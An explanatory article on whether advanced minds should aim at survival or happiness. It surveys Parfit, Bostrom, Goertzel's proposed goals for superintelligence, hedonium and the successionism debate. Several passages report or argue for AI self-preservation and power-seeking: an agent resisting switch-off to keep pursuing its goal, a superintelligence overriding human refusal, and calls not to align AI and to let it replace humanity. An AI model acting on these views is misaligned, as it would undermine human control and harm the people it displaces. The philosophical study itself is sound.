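# Survival or happiness as the end-goal of advanced minds

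## What is the choice between survival and happiness?

Survival and happiness are two answers to the question of what very capable minds should ultimately aim at. Philosophers and others who write about the long-term future ask this question because minds far more capable than ours, whether artificial or descended from us, may one day control most of what happens in our part of the universe. Such minds could prioritize survival, so that there is always someone able to understand a threat and respond to it, or happiness, so that whoever exists feels as good as possible. The two aims usually favor the same choices, since nobody can be happy after dying out, but in extreme cases they favor different ones.

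Choosing between survival and happiness is like deciding which of two imaginary civilisations has the better future. The first lasts for a trillion years. Its members are clever and careful and deflect every asteroid, but they feel almost nothing. The members of the second are intensely happy, but they die out after a thousand years.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, described a similar choice about a single life. He could live for another hundred years of extremely high quality, which he called the Century of Ecstasy, or for ever in the Drab Eternity, where nothing is bad but the only good things are muzak and potatoes. The argument for the Drab Eternity is that each day adds the same small value, so endless days must eventually add up to more than any finite amount of ecstasy. Parfit still preferred the Century of Ecstasy. He denied that the two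 kinds of value lie on one scale, so he thought no number of drab days could be as good for him. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a soul waiting to be born can choose eighty years of fulfilling human life or the faint pleasure of an oyster for as long as it likes. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived, though some accept that a long enough oyster life would be better.

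Neither case quite isolates the value of survival. The argument for the Drab Eternity is that it contains more good in total, and the same reasoning applies to the two civilisations. The long-lived one lasts a trillion years, a billion times as long as the happy one's thousand. If their populations are equal, and a year in the long-lived civilisation holds even slightly more than a billionth of the good feeling in a year of the happy one, then the long-lived civilisation holds more good feeling overall, and a person who cares only about happiness could choose it. Someone who values survival for its own sake would prefer the long-lived civilisation even if its members felt nothing, so the comparison between the two views is cleaner with the feeling set at exactly zero.

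### Why almost any end-goal calls for survival

An agent pursues an end-goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve an end-goal. Money is an instrumental goal for most people. Survival can be either, and humans usually treat it as both, so it is hard for us to tell by introspection how much of our wish to go on living is a wish for the things that living allows.

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard argument that survival is useful for almost any purpose. An agent with an end-goal that reaches into the future can often make success more likely if it is still around then, so it has a reason to try to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. For example, an agent that wanted only to calculate the decimals of pi would have reason to protect itself. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the general claim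 that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of end-goals in a wide range of situations, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Besides self-preservation, he lists keeping one's end-goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, made the same point with a chess-playing robot, which would act to prevent anyone from switching it off because it could then play no more chess.

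The argument for survival does not apply to an agent whose goal ends this afternoon. It also assumes that the agent is useful to its own goal. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a sufficiently advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its goals. If another agent would achieve them better, the AI has less reason to survive, or none.

Philosophers have also questioned how much the thesis predicts. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. He thinks the leading defences of instrumental convergence fall well short of showing that AI systems will seize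 power from humanity. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is a little more favourable. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim about power, but notes that without knowing an agent's end-goals, we cannot always tell which option gives it more power. *Instrumental Divergence*, by J. Dmitri Gallow, uses decision theory to study agents whose basic desires are picked at random, and finds biases towards preserving those desires and towards leaving less to chance.

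The choice between survival and happiness depends only on the modest part of the thesis, that survival usually helps, which none of these critics denies. Thorstad's bank robbery example is still relevant, because a civilisation that wanted happiness would find survival very useful but might refuse some ways of surviving, such as removing its members' capacity to feel.

Those who put survival first and those who put happiness first will both want to survive most of the time. They disagree about what survival is for, and which of the two to give up when they cannot have both. Happiness requires that somebody exists, but a civilisation can last without anyone in it being happy. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Losing the Future*, an essay on what AI might do to the long-term future, a particular feature of minds is likely to exist far in the future mainly if some mind wants it there. If whoever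 is in charge values happiness only as a means to something else, and finds a more efficient means, happiness may disappear.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily settle whether a mind pursues survival or happiness. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any end-goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A mind could have a great deal of that skill and use it to survive, to be happy, or to count grains of sand.

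### What might survive

People who say they value survival may mean quite different things. They may mean that particular people go on living, or that humanity continues, as it has so far, while every individual in it dies. Intelligence might also survive without humanity, in machines or in another species. The survival of consciousness is a separate possibility, because Bostrom's definition of intelligence does not guarantee that an intelligent being has any experience. Consciousness also doesn't guarantee much intelligence, since an oyster is barely conscious and could do nothing to stop an asteroid.

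What counts as an individual's survival is unclear for advanced minds. A software mind could switch bodies or copy itself exactly, and it might swap memories with others or rebuild its personality. Bostrom suggests that a population of such minds could be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He says that keeping the same goals might then be a key part of survival. This would be odd by human standards, because a person could lose their body and memories, be replaced by a stranger with the same aims, and still count as having survived.

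The survival of intelligence, whether or not it is human, is the kind of survival most directly opposed to happiness as an end-goal. Some recent writers use the word more broadly. William MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) divides the ways of improving the future into Surviving, in which humanity avoids catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and Flourishing, in which the future goes better if humanity does avoid them. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the same series, defines Surviving as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. That definition depends on what is valuable. If only experience has value, a civilisation that became permanently unfeeling within the century would not have "survived" in this sense, even if it went on protecting itself from extinction.

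### What happiness might mean

Happiness is no clearer. In everyday speech the word often means a passing feeling of contentment. For whatever is ultimately good for someone, as opposed to good as a means, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers "well-being", because that word leaves room for the possibility that a life can be good for something like a plant, which nobody would call happy. There are three standard theories of it:

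- Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.
- Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants, so that a person who wants to write a great novel has to write one, and the experience of seeming to write one is not enough.
- Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people without being just pleasure or satisfied desire. Some of them, following Aristotle, say that these things are good because they perfect human nature.

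"Flourishing" is a looser word for a life or future that goes well overall, and under the last two theories it requires more than pleasant feelings.

Theories of wellbeing differ on how bad the unfeeling civilisation is. To a hedonist, it contains nothing good. A desire theorist could say that its members wanted to survive and did, and an objective list theorist might point to the knowledge it accumulated over a trillion years. Both would have to answer philosophers who think that nothing can be good for someone who has no experiences. Survival and happiness are most sharply opposed when happiness means positive experience, which is how most people who pose the choice understand it.

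Discussions of extreme forms of pleasure-seeking often refer to hedonium, hypothetical matter organised to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the term to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. It adds that "utilitronium" sometimes means the same thing and sometimes means matter optimised for whatever a utilitarian values, such as satisfied preferences. In *Science AMA series*, Bostrom (2014) described how an AI with hedonism as its end-goal might make hedonium. The AI would turn matter into efficient computers and run digital minds on them in states of euphoria. To get more pleasure from the same resources, it would leave out every faculty that pleasure does not need, which might include memory, perception, language and executive function (the ability to plan and control one's actions). It might also replace frequently repeated computations with stored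 answers, or let many minds share most of their machinery. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) describes a supposed duty to go further and send out self-copying probes that would spread such matter across the galaxy and beyond at close to the speed of light.

Wireheading means producing reward or pleasure directly, without the achievements that normally cause it. The name comes from experiments in which scientists ran wires into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats ignored food and sex to keep pressing a button that activated the wires. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its designers define its goal as making that counter as high as possible, the robot can raise the counter without playing chess. If they define the goal as winning games in the outside world, raising the counter directly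 doesn't help the robot achieve it.

Making hedonium is different from wireheading, though people confuse the two. An AI that makes hedonium pursues a goal in the outside world, and may be alert and hard-working throughout. A wireheaded chess robot may feel no pleasure at all. Survival also remains useful to a wireheaded agent. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* describes a wireheaded version of AIXI, a theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent, as caring about the outside world only where it affects its own chance of survival. The rats had no such concern, which is partly why they are a poor model of a very intelligent reward-seeker.

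### The four combinations

A future can be lasting or brief, and it can be happy or "not happy", which here means that nobody feels anything, good or bad. Someone whose only end-goal is the survival of intelligence would rank the four combinations differently from someone whose only end-goal is the total amount of positive experience.

| Future | Ranking if only survival matters | Ranking if only positive experience matters |
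|---|---|---|
| Lasting and happy | Joint first | First |
| Lasting, not happy | Joint first | Joint last |
| Brief and happy | Joint last | Second |
| Brief, not happy | Joint last | Joint last |

Both rankings put the lasting happy future above the brief happy one and the brief unfeeling one. Of the six pairs the four futures make, the rankings put only one in opposite order, the lasting unfeeling future and the brief happy one. That pair is the choice between the two civilisations.

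In the remaining three pairs, one side has a preference and the other is indifferent. Given two futures that last equally long, a person who cares only about survival does not mind which is happy. A person who cares only about experience does not mind how long an unfeeling future lasts. Hardly anyone is this single-minded. Most people who value survival would also prefer the happy future if it lasted just as long, and using happiness as a tie-breaker in this way removes much of the disagreement.

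Suffering brings back some of the conflict between the two goals. If "not happy" means miserable, someone who cares only about experience will want the miserable future to be as short as possible, while someone who cares only about survival will want it to last. The extreme case is an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. MacAskill places s-risks under Flourishing rather than Surviving, which fits because a civilisation in endless torment has still survived.

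It also matters whether the happiness goal concerns the total amount of happiness or only how happy existing minds are. If only how happy they are matters, a thousand blissful years are as good as a trillion, so there is no reason to prefer the longer future. Most of the case for happiness-seekers to care about the far future depends on the goal being total happiness.

### Where the two goals conflict

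One kind of conflict is over what has value, and better engineering would not resolve it. Two people could agree on every fact about the two civilisations and still disagree about which is better, because one sees something good in an unfeeling intelligence that survives and the other considers it mere machinery.

Another disagreement is over whether happy minds can function and compete. A mind made of Bostrom's hedonium would have no perception or executive function, so it could not notice a threat or plan a response, and another mind would have to guard it. But hedonium is the extreme case, and its helplessness does not show that a mind which feels good most of the time would also be helpless. Even a happy mind that could cope with asteroids might lose to rivals that put all their resources into growth and none into happiness. These are questions of fact, but nobody has yet been able to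 test them.

The last kind of conflict is over how to divide resources. Bostrom points out that mature technology could turn the same matter and energy to almost any use, including more lives and civilisations or backup systems and perimeter defences. Resources used for defence are then unavailable for the lives being defended. Even two people who want a future that is both lasting and happy can therefore disagree about how much defence to build, and whether to build it before there is anyone to protect. MacAskill raises a present-day form of this disagreement when he argues that work on improving the future deserves roughly as much priority as work on ensuring there is one.

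## Which end-goals have been proposed for advanced minds?

Most end-goals that people have proposed for advanced minds are neither survival nor happiness alone. Several writers started with happiness and added something to it, because a future with only happiness seemed to leave too much out. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004) took this approach in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* and compared his proposal with others. He used "Transcension", a word he borrowed from the novelist Damien Broderick, to mean the point at which technology fundamentally changes the nature of life and mind, whether quickly or slowly. He wanted a principle that could guide minds after that change, general enough to make sense outside human society but definite enough to rule something out.

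Goertzel did not think anyone could prove such a principle. In his view, reason can show whether a set of rules serves a principle, but the choice of principle is ultimately not rational. So he mostly worked out what might happen if powerful minds adopted each principle, and said which outcomes he liked.

### Happiness, growth and choice

Cosmic Hedonism is Goertzel's name for the goal of maximising total happiness in the universe. Nobody has a precise definition of happiness, but an agent with this goal could look for one as part of its work. Goertzel worried more about what he called the problem of the "universal orgasm". The happiest possible universe might be a single wave of ecstasy, with no thought in it and nothing we would recognise as life. This is hedonium on the largest scale, and a Cosmic Hedonist would have no reason to object to it.

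His first repair was the Principle of Joyous Growth, which is to maximise happiness but also maximise growth. By growth he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. A constant ecstatic scream adds no new patterns, so it does badly on growth however pleasant it is. Ecstasy that kept becoming more intricate would do well. (David Pearce's gradients of bliss, in which minds always feel good but feel better or worse according to events, would also avoid the constant scream, without making growth a goal.)

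Growth does not guarantee survival, because patterns can become more complex without anybody there to notice, and new ones can replace old ones, including us. Goertzel accepted that a universe run on Joyous Growth would probably not keep the human race, because humans are far from maximally happy and are "basically begging to be transcended". An agent could even follow the principle by painlessly killing unhappy or unproductive minds and replacing them with better ones.

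Goertzel added choice to discourage this. Voluntary Joyous Growth, the principle he prefers, is to maximise happiness, growth and choice together. It allows people to choose to be unhappy or to stagnate. If a superhuman AI worked out that it could produce more joy and growth by using the matter in human bodies for something else, it would have to take the humans' refusal into account, but could sometimes override it. When two beings want incompatible things, Goertzel sides with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall, which might often be the superintelligence.

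Another proposal puts choice first and uses happiness and growth only to settle conflicts between choices. Goertzel calls this Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism. He objects that every mind in the universe might choose to live alone in a simulated world, playing video games. Their choices would then never conflict, so the minds could stay unhappy and stagnant forever without violating the principle.

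### Why "maximise all three" is not yet a goal

Goertzel recognised that one usually can't maximise several quantities at once, and said that in practice one has to maximise a weighted average. The result then depends largely on the weights. The table shows invented scores from 0 to 10 for happiness, growth and choice in four imaginary futures, followed by their weighted averages. In the last three columns, one quantity has 60% of the weight and the other two have 20% each. The highest average in each column is in bold.

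| Future | Happiness | Growth | Choice | Equal weights | 60% happiness | 60% growth | 60% choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal orgasm | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | **6.0** | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Restless expansion | 3 | 10 | 3 | 5.3 | 4.4 | **7.2** | 4.4 |
| Private game worlds | 5 | 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.6 | **7.2** |
| Mixed civilisation | 6 | 6 | 5 | **5.7** | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Each future scores highest under one set of weights, but none is best for happiness, growth and choice all at once. An agent told to maximise all three, but not how to weight them, would have no way to pick a future.

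The universal orgasm scores highest when happiness has 60% of the weight, even though the remaining 40% goes to qualities it lacks. Goertzel wrote that Joyous Growth rules this outcome out, but a weighted average only makes it less attractive. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would rule it out. The mixed civilisation then gets 180, restless expansion 90, the game worlds 50 and the universal orgasm zero. However, a happy and free civilisation that had stopped growing would also score zero.

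The ranking also depends on the units used to measure growth. If every growth score were doubled, restless expansion would beat the mixed civilisation under equal weights, by 8.7 to 7.7, even though neither future had changed. To choose a scale, someone would have to decide how much new complexity is worth a given amount of happiness, and Goertzel left that open.

The table omits how long each future lasts. If the scores describe an average year, a universal orgasm that lasted twice as long as the mixed civilisation would have a higher total score even under equal weights. But it is unlikely to last longer, because it would be unable to think and so could not protect itself as a civilisation can, unless something else protected it.

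### Preserving what already exists

Philip Sutton, who reviewed an earlier version of Goertzel's essay, objected that it left out a value very important to him, the preservation of what already exists. Goertzel named this value Nostalgia and said he had omitted it because it mattered little to him. For the things he is fond of, such as Jimi Hendrix CDs and Saturday mornings in bed, he thinks it is enough that he can choose to keep them. He also thought that growth and preservation conflict only in a "full" universe, where all matter and energy belong to patterns that somebody wants to keep. Otherwise, minds could leave the treasured parts alone and build in the rest. He would choose growth in a full universe. But whether the universe is full depends on what people treasure, so one person who wanted every galaxy left untouched would be enough to make it full.

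Human Preservationism holds that the survival of the human race matters most. It permits superhuman minds to exist alongside humans but forbids humans to stop being human, even if all of them want to. Goertzel knew of no serious transhumanist who held this view, since few of them would force anyone to remain human. He was willing to consider nearly the opposite, the wisdom of a species that recognises when its time is over and ends itself gracefully, which he called the "Tao of Speciecide". He saw some beauty in this but did not want humanity to do it. Unlike Human Preservationism, Voluntary Joyous Growth would permit it if the species agreed.

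Cautious Developmentalism is milder. It holds that if things are basically good, we should keep them that way and explore changes only very carefully. Its most extreme form leaves the whole decision about Transcension to later generations. This is more a policy than an end-goal, since a hedonist unsure how to make a happy universe could adopt it for a while, and so could someone who cared about growth.

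In an email discussion, Rafal Smigrodzki proposed a rule that contains no values: "Find rules that will be accepted." He modeled it on the philosopher Karl Popper's rule for science, under which scientists should look for conjectures with more empirical content than earlier ones, whatever the subject. Smigrodzki's rule still depends on minds surviving. Only a mind with a will of its own can accept or reject a rule, so an agent following Smigrodzki would first have to find a community of such minds or keep one in existence.

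Goertzel tried to derive much more from Smigrodzki's rule. Minds sometimes accept rules that are bad for them, out of ignorance or self-delusion, so he thought the community should become steadily more intelligent and self-aware. He also suggested that happiness is roughly the state of a mind that gets to decide enough of its own future. With these additions, the rule becomes very like Voluntary Joyous Growth. But the suggestion about happiness is weak, because people often get their way and are still miserable. An agent could also satisfy the rule's original wording by creating minds that accept anything.

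Smigrodzki later offered a still more abstract version, under which rules need only achieve their own stated goals. Goertzel pointed out that this allows goals that hardly anyone but a psychopath would accept. Rules for emptying the universe of minds would qualify if they worked, because this version no longer requires acceptance and so no longer requires anyone to survive.

### "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother"

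Goertzel saw two strong options for humanity, which he nicknamed AI Buddha and AI Big Brother. AI Buddha would follow some version of Voluntary Joyous Growth, rewrite itself repeatedly and become vastly superintelligent. AI Big Brother, which he also called the Singularity Steward, would have stability as a main goal. It would be somewhat smarter than people but would not try to improve itself, and it would keep itself and humanity much as they are. The Steward would search surveillance data for anyone developing dangerous technology, and in extreme cases might alter the brains of researchers determined to start a Transcension on their own. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single highest decision-maker of this kind.

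Life under the Steward need not be unhappy. Goertzel imagined small city-states of like-minded people who no longer had to worry about poverty or attack and could still make progress in mathematics, music and art. The Steward could limit people's choices only where their plans might threaten humanity's existence. It favors stability, giving up most of what minds might become for a better chance of keeping what they have, while AI Buddha favors growth and risks what they have for something that might be far better.

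Stability may be a poor way to survive, though. A guardian only slightly more intelligent than humans could miss a threat that a greater mind would understand. Goertzel allowed for this by letting the Steward increase its intelligence in an emergency such as an alien invasion. But the Steward would have to recognise the emergency in time, and it would then be increasing its own intelligence, which its builders had tried to avoid.

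AI Buddha has the opposite weakness, because it might survive while its goals did not. Nobody knew in 2004 how an AI's goals would change as it repeatedly rewrote itself. Goertzel guessed that abstract principles like joy, growth and choice would last longer than specific rules such as "Don't kill humans". He doubted that Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideal of humaneness, the qualities that people wish they had more of, would last, because he thought it too messy. He hoped to test these ideas on simple self-modifying systems. He also thought that an AI would probably seize everything for itself only if somebody programmed it with a lust for power. That is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's later argument that extra resources are useful for almost any goal.

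Goertzel tentatively preferred AI Buddha. His plan was to study less advanced AI first, explain the results to the public, and build the Steward if self-improving AI looked too dangerous. The Steward could then help a few scientists research Transcension slowly, and would go ahead with it only if both the Steward and the vast majority of people agreed. He did not think anyone could guarantee that people could keep living as they do now if they wanted to. He thought it was more honest to admit this and try to persuade people that the risk was worth taking.

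### A worthy successor to humanity

Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI research company and hosts the podcast *The Trajectory*, asks a similar question about who should come after us. He uses the phrase "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence that deserves to steer the future beyond humanity. In an interview with John Koetsier, *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he sorted people's hopes into three camps. The preservation camp wants no minds beyond the human. The progression camp would accept brain enhancement and strong AI, mostly as tools, with human identity and values still at the centre. The ascension camp hopes that intelligence will develop as far beyond us as we have beyond our remote ancestors.

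Faggella belongs to the ascension camp. He argues that humans came from fish, and long before that from something like wriggling amino acids. Our lives are far richer than an amino acid's, and presumably other lives could be richer than ours by as much again. A worthy successor would go on spreading value through the galaxy, as life has so far done on Earth. His standard combines richer experience with continuing expansion, but how the two fit together is less clear. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) takes "potentia", Faggella's term for what we have a duty to pass on, to mean something like the spark of life, but Shapiro is not certain that he has understood it.

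The comparison with amino acids supports less than Faggella needs. Evolution produced feeling where there had been none, and a machine successor could remove it while becoming more capable. Faggella says a worthy successor will not come automatically, and that it would be a mistake to run the first thing resembling strong AI on a huge number of chips and hope for the best. He wants enough international coordination to avoid a reckless race.

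He also told Koetsier that a computer the size of a sugar cube might simulate a trillion years of bliss in about six hours of Earth time, with pleasures a thousand times greater than falling in love or eating ice cream. Someone who values the total amount of experience could count this as a trillion years of happiness, but someone who values survival would count only the six hours.

Faggella has put the question of a worthy successor to philosophers and scientists, and their answers differ over what makes one worthy:

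- He called his interview with Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher known for his work on animals and global poverty, *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*. Joy alone might lead back to the universal orgasm, but exploring what is good requires minds that can still think.
- For the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, the title was *Blooming the Space of Intelligence and Value*. This puts the emphasis on diversity, on there being more kinds of mind and more things worth valuing, and is closer to Goertzel's growth than to his happiness.
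- Joe Carlsmith, who works on AI alignment and moral philosophy, thinks of the successor as a civilisation guided towards greater wisdom. According to the summary of *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, he treats AI as a set of tools that could help us to think more clearly and find out what is good, and not as a replacement for us.
- The astronomer Martin Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the condition for giving way is in the title.

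Rees's condition would exclude an unfeeling successor, however good it was at surviving, but not a miserable one, because suffering is also conscious. Singer's emphasis on joy addresses that case. Carlsmith leaves the end-goal for a wiser civilisation to settle, which requires someone to survive long enough to become wiser.

The economist Robin Hanson proposes a standard unrelated to feeling. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that advanced AIs are literally our descendants under the general theory of Darwinian selection. That theory covers anything that tends to cause similar things in the future, with or without DNA, and AIs are inheriting our culture. He says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more from us, most need our support, do the least harm to other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread widely in many different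 circumstances. He considers a lineage that can continue indefinitely much more valuable than one that soon ends.

Hanson's test could favour an unfeeling machine lineage over a happy one that would die out. It explains why evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, but we might still ask whether we should want what evolution inclines us to want. A reader replied on the same page that people are attached to particular people and to humanity, and rarely care about descendants merely as descendants.

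### Should AI replace humanity?

Faggella and Rees are open to humanity giving way to something better. This idea became a public dispute in 2025 and 2026 under the name "successionism". In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel described AI successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir. They think it might become morally better than we are, so it would be wrong to hold it down or align it with human values, and they would hand over the world even if humanity then died out.

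Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, has expressed one version of this view. David A. Price interviewed him for a Wall Street Journal essay on the "cheerful apocalyptics", which Frank Landymore described in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. In an extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off. When Price asked how he would feel if AIs decided to wipe out humanity, he began by saying that there was nothing sacred about human DNA. That does not answer people who object because they and everyone they love would be dead.

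Other arguments for replacement appeal to ability. Shapiro, who used to believe in replacement but no longer does, cites Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. Tegmark distinguishes organisms that change mainly by evolution, humans, who can also learn, and machines that could redesign both their software and their hardware. Shapiro finds it hard to deny that machines could surpass us at changing themselves. If they can, they are probably better suited to surviving whatever happens to them. But this is a reason to prefer machines only if we already value the survival of intelligence, and it leaves open whether they would enjoy their existence.

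*Why I am not a successionist* takes the opposite view, based on attachment to our own descendants. It argues that a future in which they spread across the planets can be preferable to one run by an aligned AI, even if it arrives more slowly and contains fewer objective "utils" (units of value). The essay compares human descent from apes with a story in which apes raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became intelligent and virtuous, peacefully sterilised the apes and took over the planet. A successionist could reply that if we were llamas, we might have no complaint. The essay accepts that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were nearly inevitable, so even this opponent of successionism sees some value in intelligence outlasting us.

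Some of the dispute is about what counts as replacement. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile P. Torres argues that the label hides a wider wish in Silicon Valley for posthumans to supplant our species. Many people who reject AI successionism, Torres says, want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, such as uploaded minds. Torres's earlier *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) discusses an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated over whether the human race should endure. Thiel said yes, then explained that he wanted technology to transform people radically and make them immortal. Even if the two agreed about what would happen to every person, Thiel could call the outcome survival, while Torres calls it extinction.

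OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written about AI both as a possible successor to humans and as a tool for them. According to The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman wrote in 2017 that humans could be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or could merge with it. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. In May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to augment people, not entities to replace them. Elon Musk used the bootloader image in October 2026, when, as Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace us, and the AI critic Gary Marcus was horrified. Musk did not say in that remark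 whether the superintelligence would feel anything.

Humans could hand over control without dying out, since an AI could run the world and look after them very well. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found that many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI lab told her that he did not prefer it but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and that it was still much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that such a future leaves little room for human self-determination. People in it might be alive and happy, so her objection rests on the value that Goertzel called choice. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, made a related objection in 2026, writing that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI and that the industry should build technology that gives all humans more agency (Common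 Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

A 2026 newsletter from Forethought argues for a handover to AIs that reflect carefully on morality. Its reasoning is that the future is likely to fall far short of its potential by default, and human values will change greatly over long periods anyway, so a handover only has to improve on that default. The newsletter also proposes a deal in which present human values govern the nearby region of space while AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. In theory, both sides get most of what they want because the distant regions are so much larger. The deal depends on the AIs respecting the border long after humans can no longer enforce it.

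Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* examines why such ideas spread. The risks of AI are painful to think about, and an ideology that presents our replacement as heroic or inevitable relieves the discomfort. This could explain why people would find successionism attractive even if it were false. But it isn't evidence that successionism is false, since true beliefs can also be comforting.

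### Which proposals aim at survival, and which at experience

Several of the proposals give a role to both survival and experience, but seldom the same role.

| Proposal | Place of experience | Place of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmic Hedonism | The only end-goal | A means to more happiness |
| Joyous Growth | One of two end-goals, with growth | A means, and existing minds are replaceable |
| Voluntary Joyous Growth | One of three end-goals | Counts if minds choose it |
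| Sutton's preservation | Worth keeping where it exists | End-goal, for whatever exists now |
| Smigrodzki's original rule | Not mentioned | Necessary, since someone must accept the rules |
| Human Preservationism | Not mentioned | End-goal, for humans only |
| Cautious Developmentalism | Protected if life is already good | The priority for the time being |
| Faggella's worthy successor | Part of the end-goal, as richness | Part of the end-goal, as the expansion of life |
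| Singer's joy | End-goal, alongside exploring the good | A means |
| Sandberg's diversity | Left open | A means to more kinds of mind and value |
| Carlsmith's wiser civilisation | Left open | Necessary, to have time to become wiser |
| Rees's conscious successors | The condition for stepping aside | Passes from humans to their successors |
| Hanson's descendants | Not mentioned | Close to an end-goal, for a lineage that spreads |

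Only Cosmic Hedonism has experience as its sole end-goal, and Goertzel abandoned it at once because of the universal orgasm. None of the proposals aims only for some intelligence to survive, whatever it is like. Human Preservationism protects one species, and Sutton's preservation extends to things that have no intelligence. Hanson comes nearest, although he also wants the survivors to resemble us and to do little harm to our other descendants. He might choose the unfeeling civilisation that lasts a trillion years over the blissful one that lasts a thousand, but Rees would presumably not step aside for the unfeeling one.

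## Is positive experience the only thing that makes a future good?

Goertzel's dislike of the "universal orgasm" doesn't show where the argument for hedonism goes wrong, and that argument is short:

1. Nothing can be good or bad for a being that feels nothing.
2. Pleasure is good, and pain is bad, because of how they feel.
3. Nothing else is good or bad in itself.
4. A pleasure is equally good whoever has it and wherever it occurs, and separate pleasures add up.
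5. So the best future is the one with the most pleasure, after subtracting the pain.

The first two claims are the most persuasive. A stone can't mind being kicked, and anyone with toothache knows it is bad without needing a theory. But these claims don't rule out other goods. Even if only beings with feelings can benefit from anything, they might benefit from more than pleasure. Hedonists have to defend separately the claim that nothing but pleasure is good in itself, and most of the dispute about hedonism is over that claim.

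In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, the philosopher Roger Crisp defines hedonism as a view about what is good for a being. Someone could accept that view and still think a future contains things that are good without being good for anybody, such as a beautiful planet no one ever sees. To conclude that pleasure is all that makes a future good, a hedonist also has to deny that anything can be good in this way.

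Desire theorists can point to an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses against hedonism. Stoicus, a quiet man, wants peace without any sensory pleasure and gets it. His life seems to go well. A hedonist can reply that Stoicus enjoys his peace, and that this enjoyment is a pleasure even if it isn't a sensation like warmth or sweetness. But "pleasure" then covers very different experiences, which may have little in common beyond the name.

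A weaker premise, which almost anyone could accept, is that more enjoyable music, art and relationships are more valuable than less enjoyable ones, other things being equal. This premise appears in *Superhappiness*, in which David Pearce's organisation, BLTC, replies to critics. People who think friendship is good in itself can agree with it, but it gives them no reason to replace the friendship with the enjoyment.

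### From pleasure to hedonium

Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. If well-being is just pleasure, a total utilitarian in charge of a galaxy would try to get as much pleasure as possible from a fixed supply of matter and energy. Human beings are unlikely to be the best way to do this, because their brains use energy on faculties that hedonium would lack.

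Suppose people produce one unit of pleasure from each unit of energy, and hedonium produces fifty. Nobody knows the real figures. With 1,000 units of energy, a civilisation of people would produce 1,000 units of pleasure, and a galaxy of hedonium would produce 50,000. If the planners set aside a tenth of the energy for people, the people would produce 100 units and the hedonium 45,000. The total would be 45,100, which is 4,900 less than if hedonium had used all the energy.

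To a total utilitarian, the trillionth blissful mind adds as much value as the first, so there would never be so much hedonium that the remaining energy might as well go to something else. People could keep a place in this galaxy only by being useful, for example by guarding the hedonium.

This case for hedonium assumes that pleasure can be measured on a single scale, and BLTC accepts that the existence of such a scale is controversial. In rats, the most important "hedonic hotspots" include a cubic millimetre of tissue in a brain region called the ventral pallidum, but knowing where pleasure happens does not provide a unit for measuring it. Anyone building hedonium would also have to know which matter feels anything, since a galaxy of wireheaded programs that felt nothing would be worthless by the hedonist's own standard.

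If two exact copies of a blissful mind don't contain twice as much bliss as one, the builders would need to make many different blissful minds, which could be much less efficient.

### The experience machine

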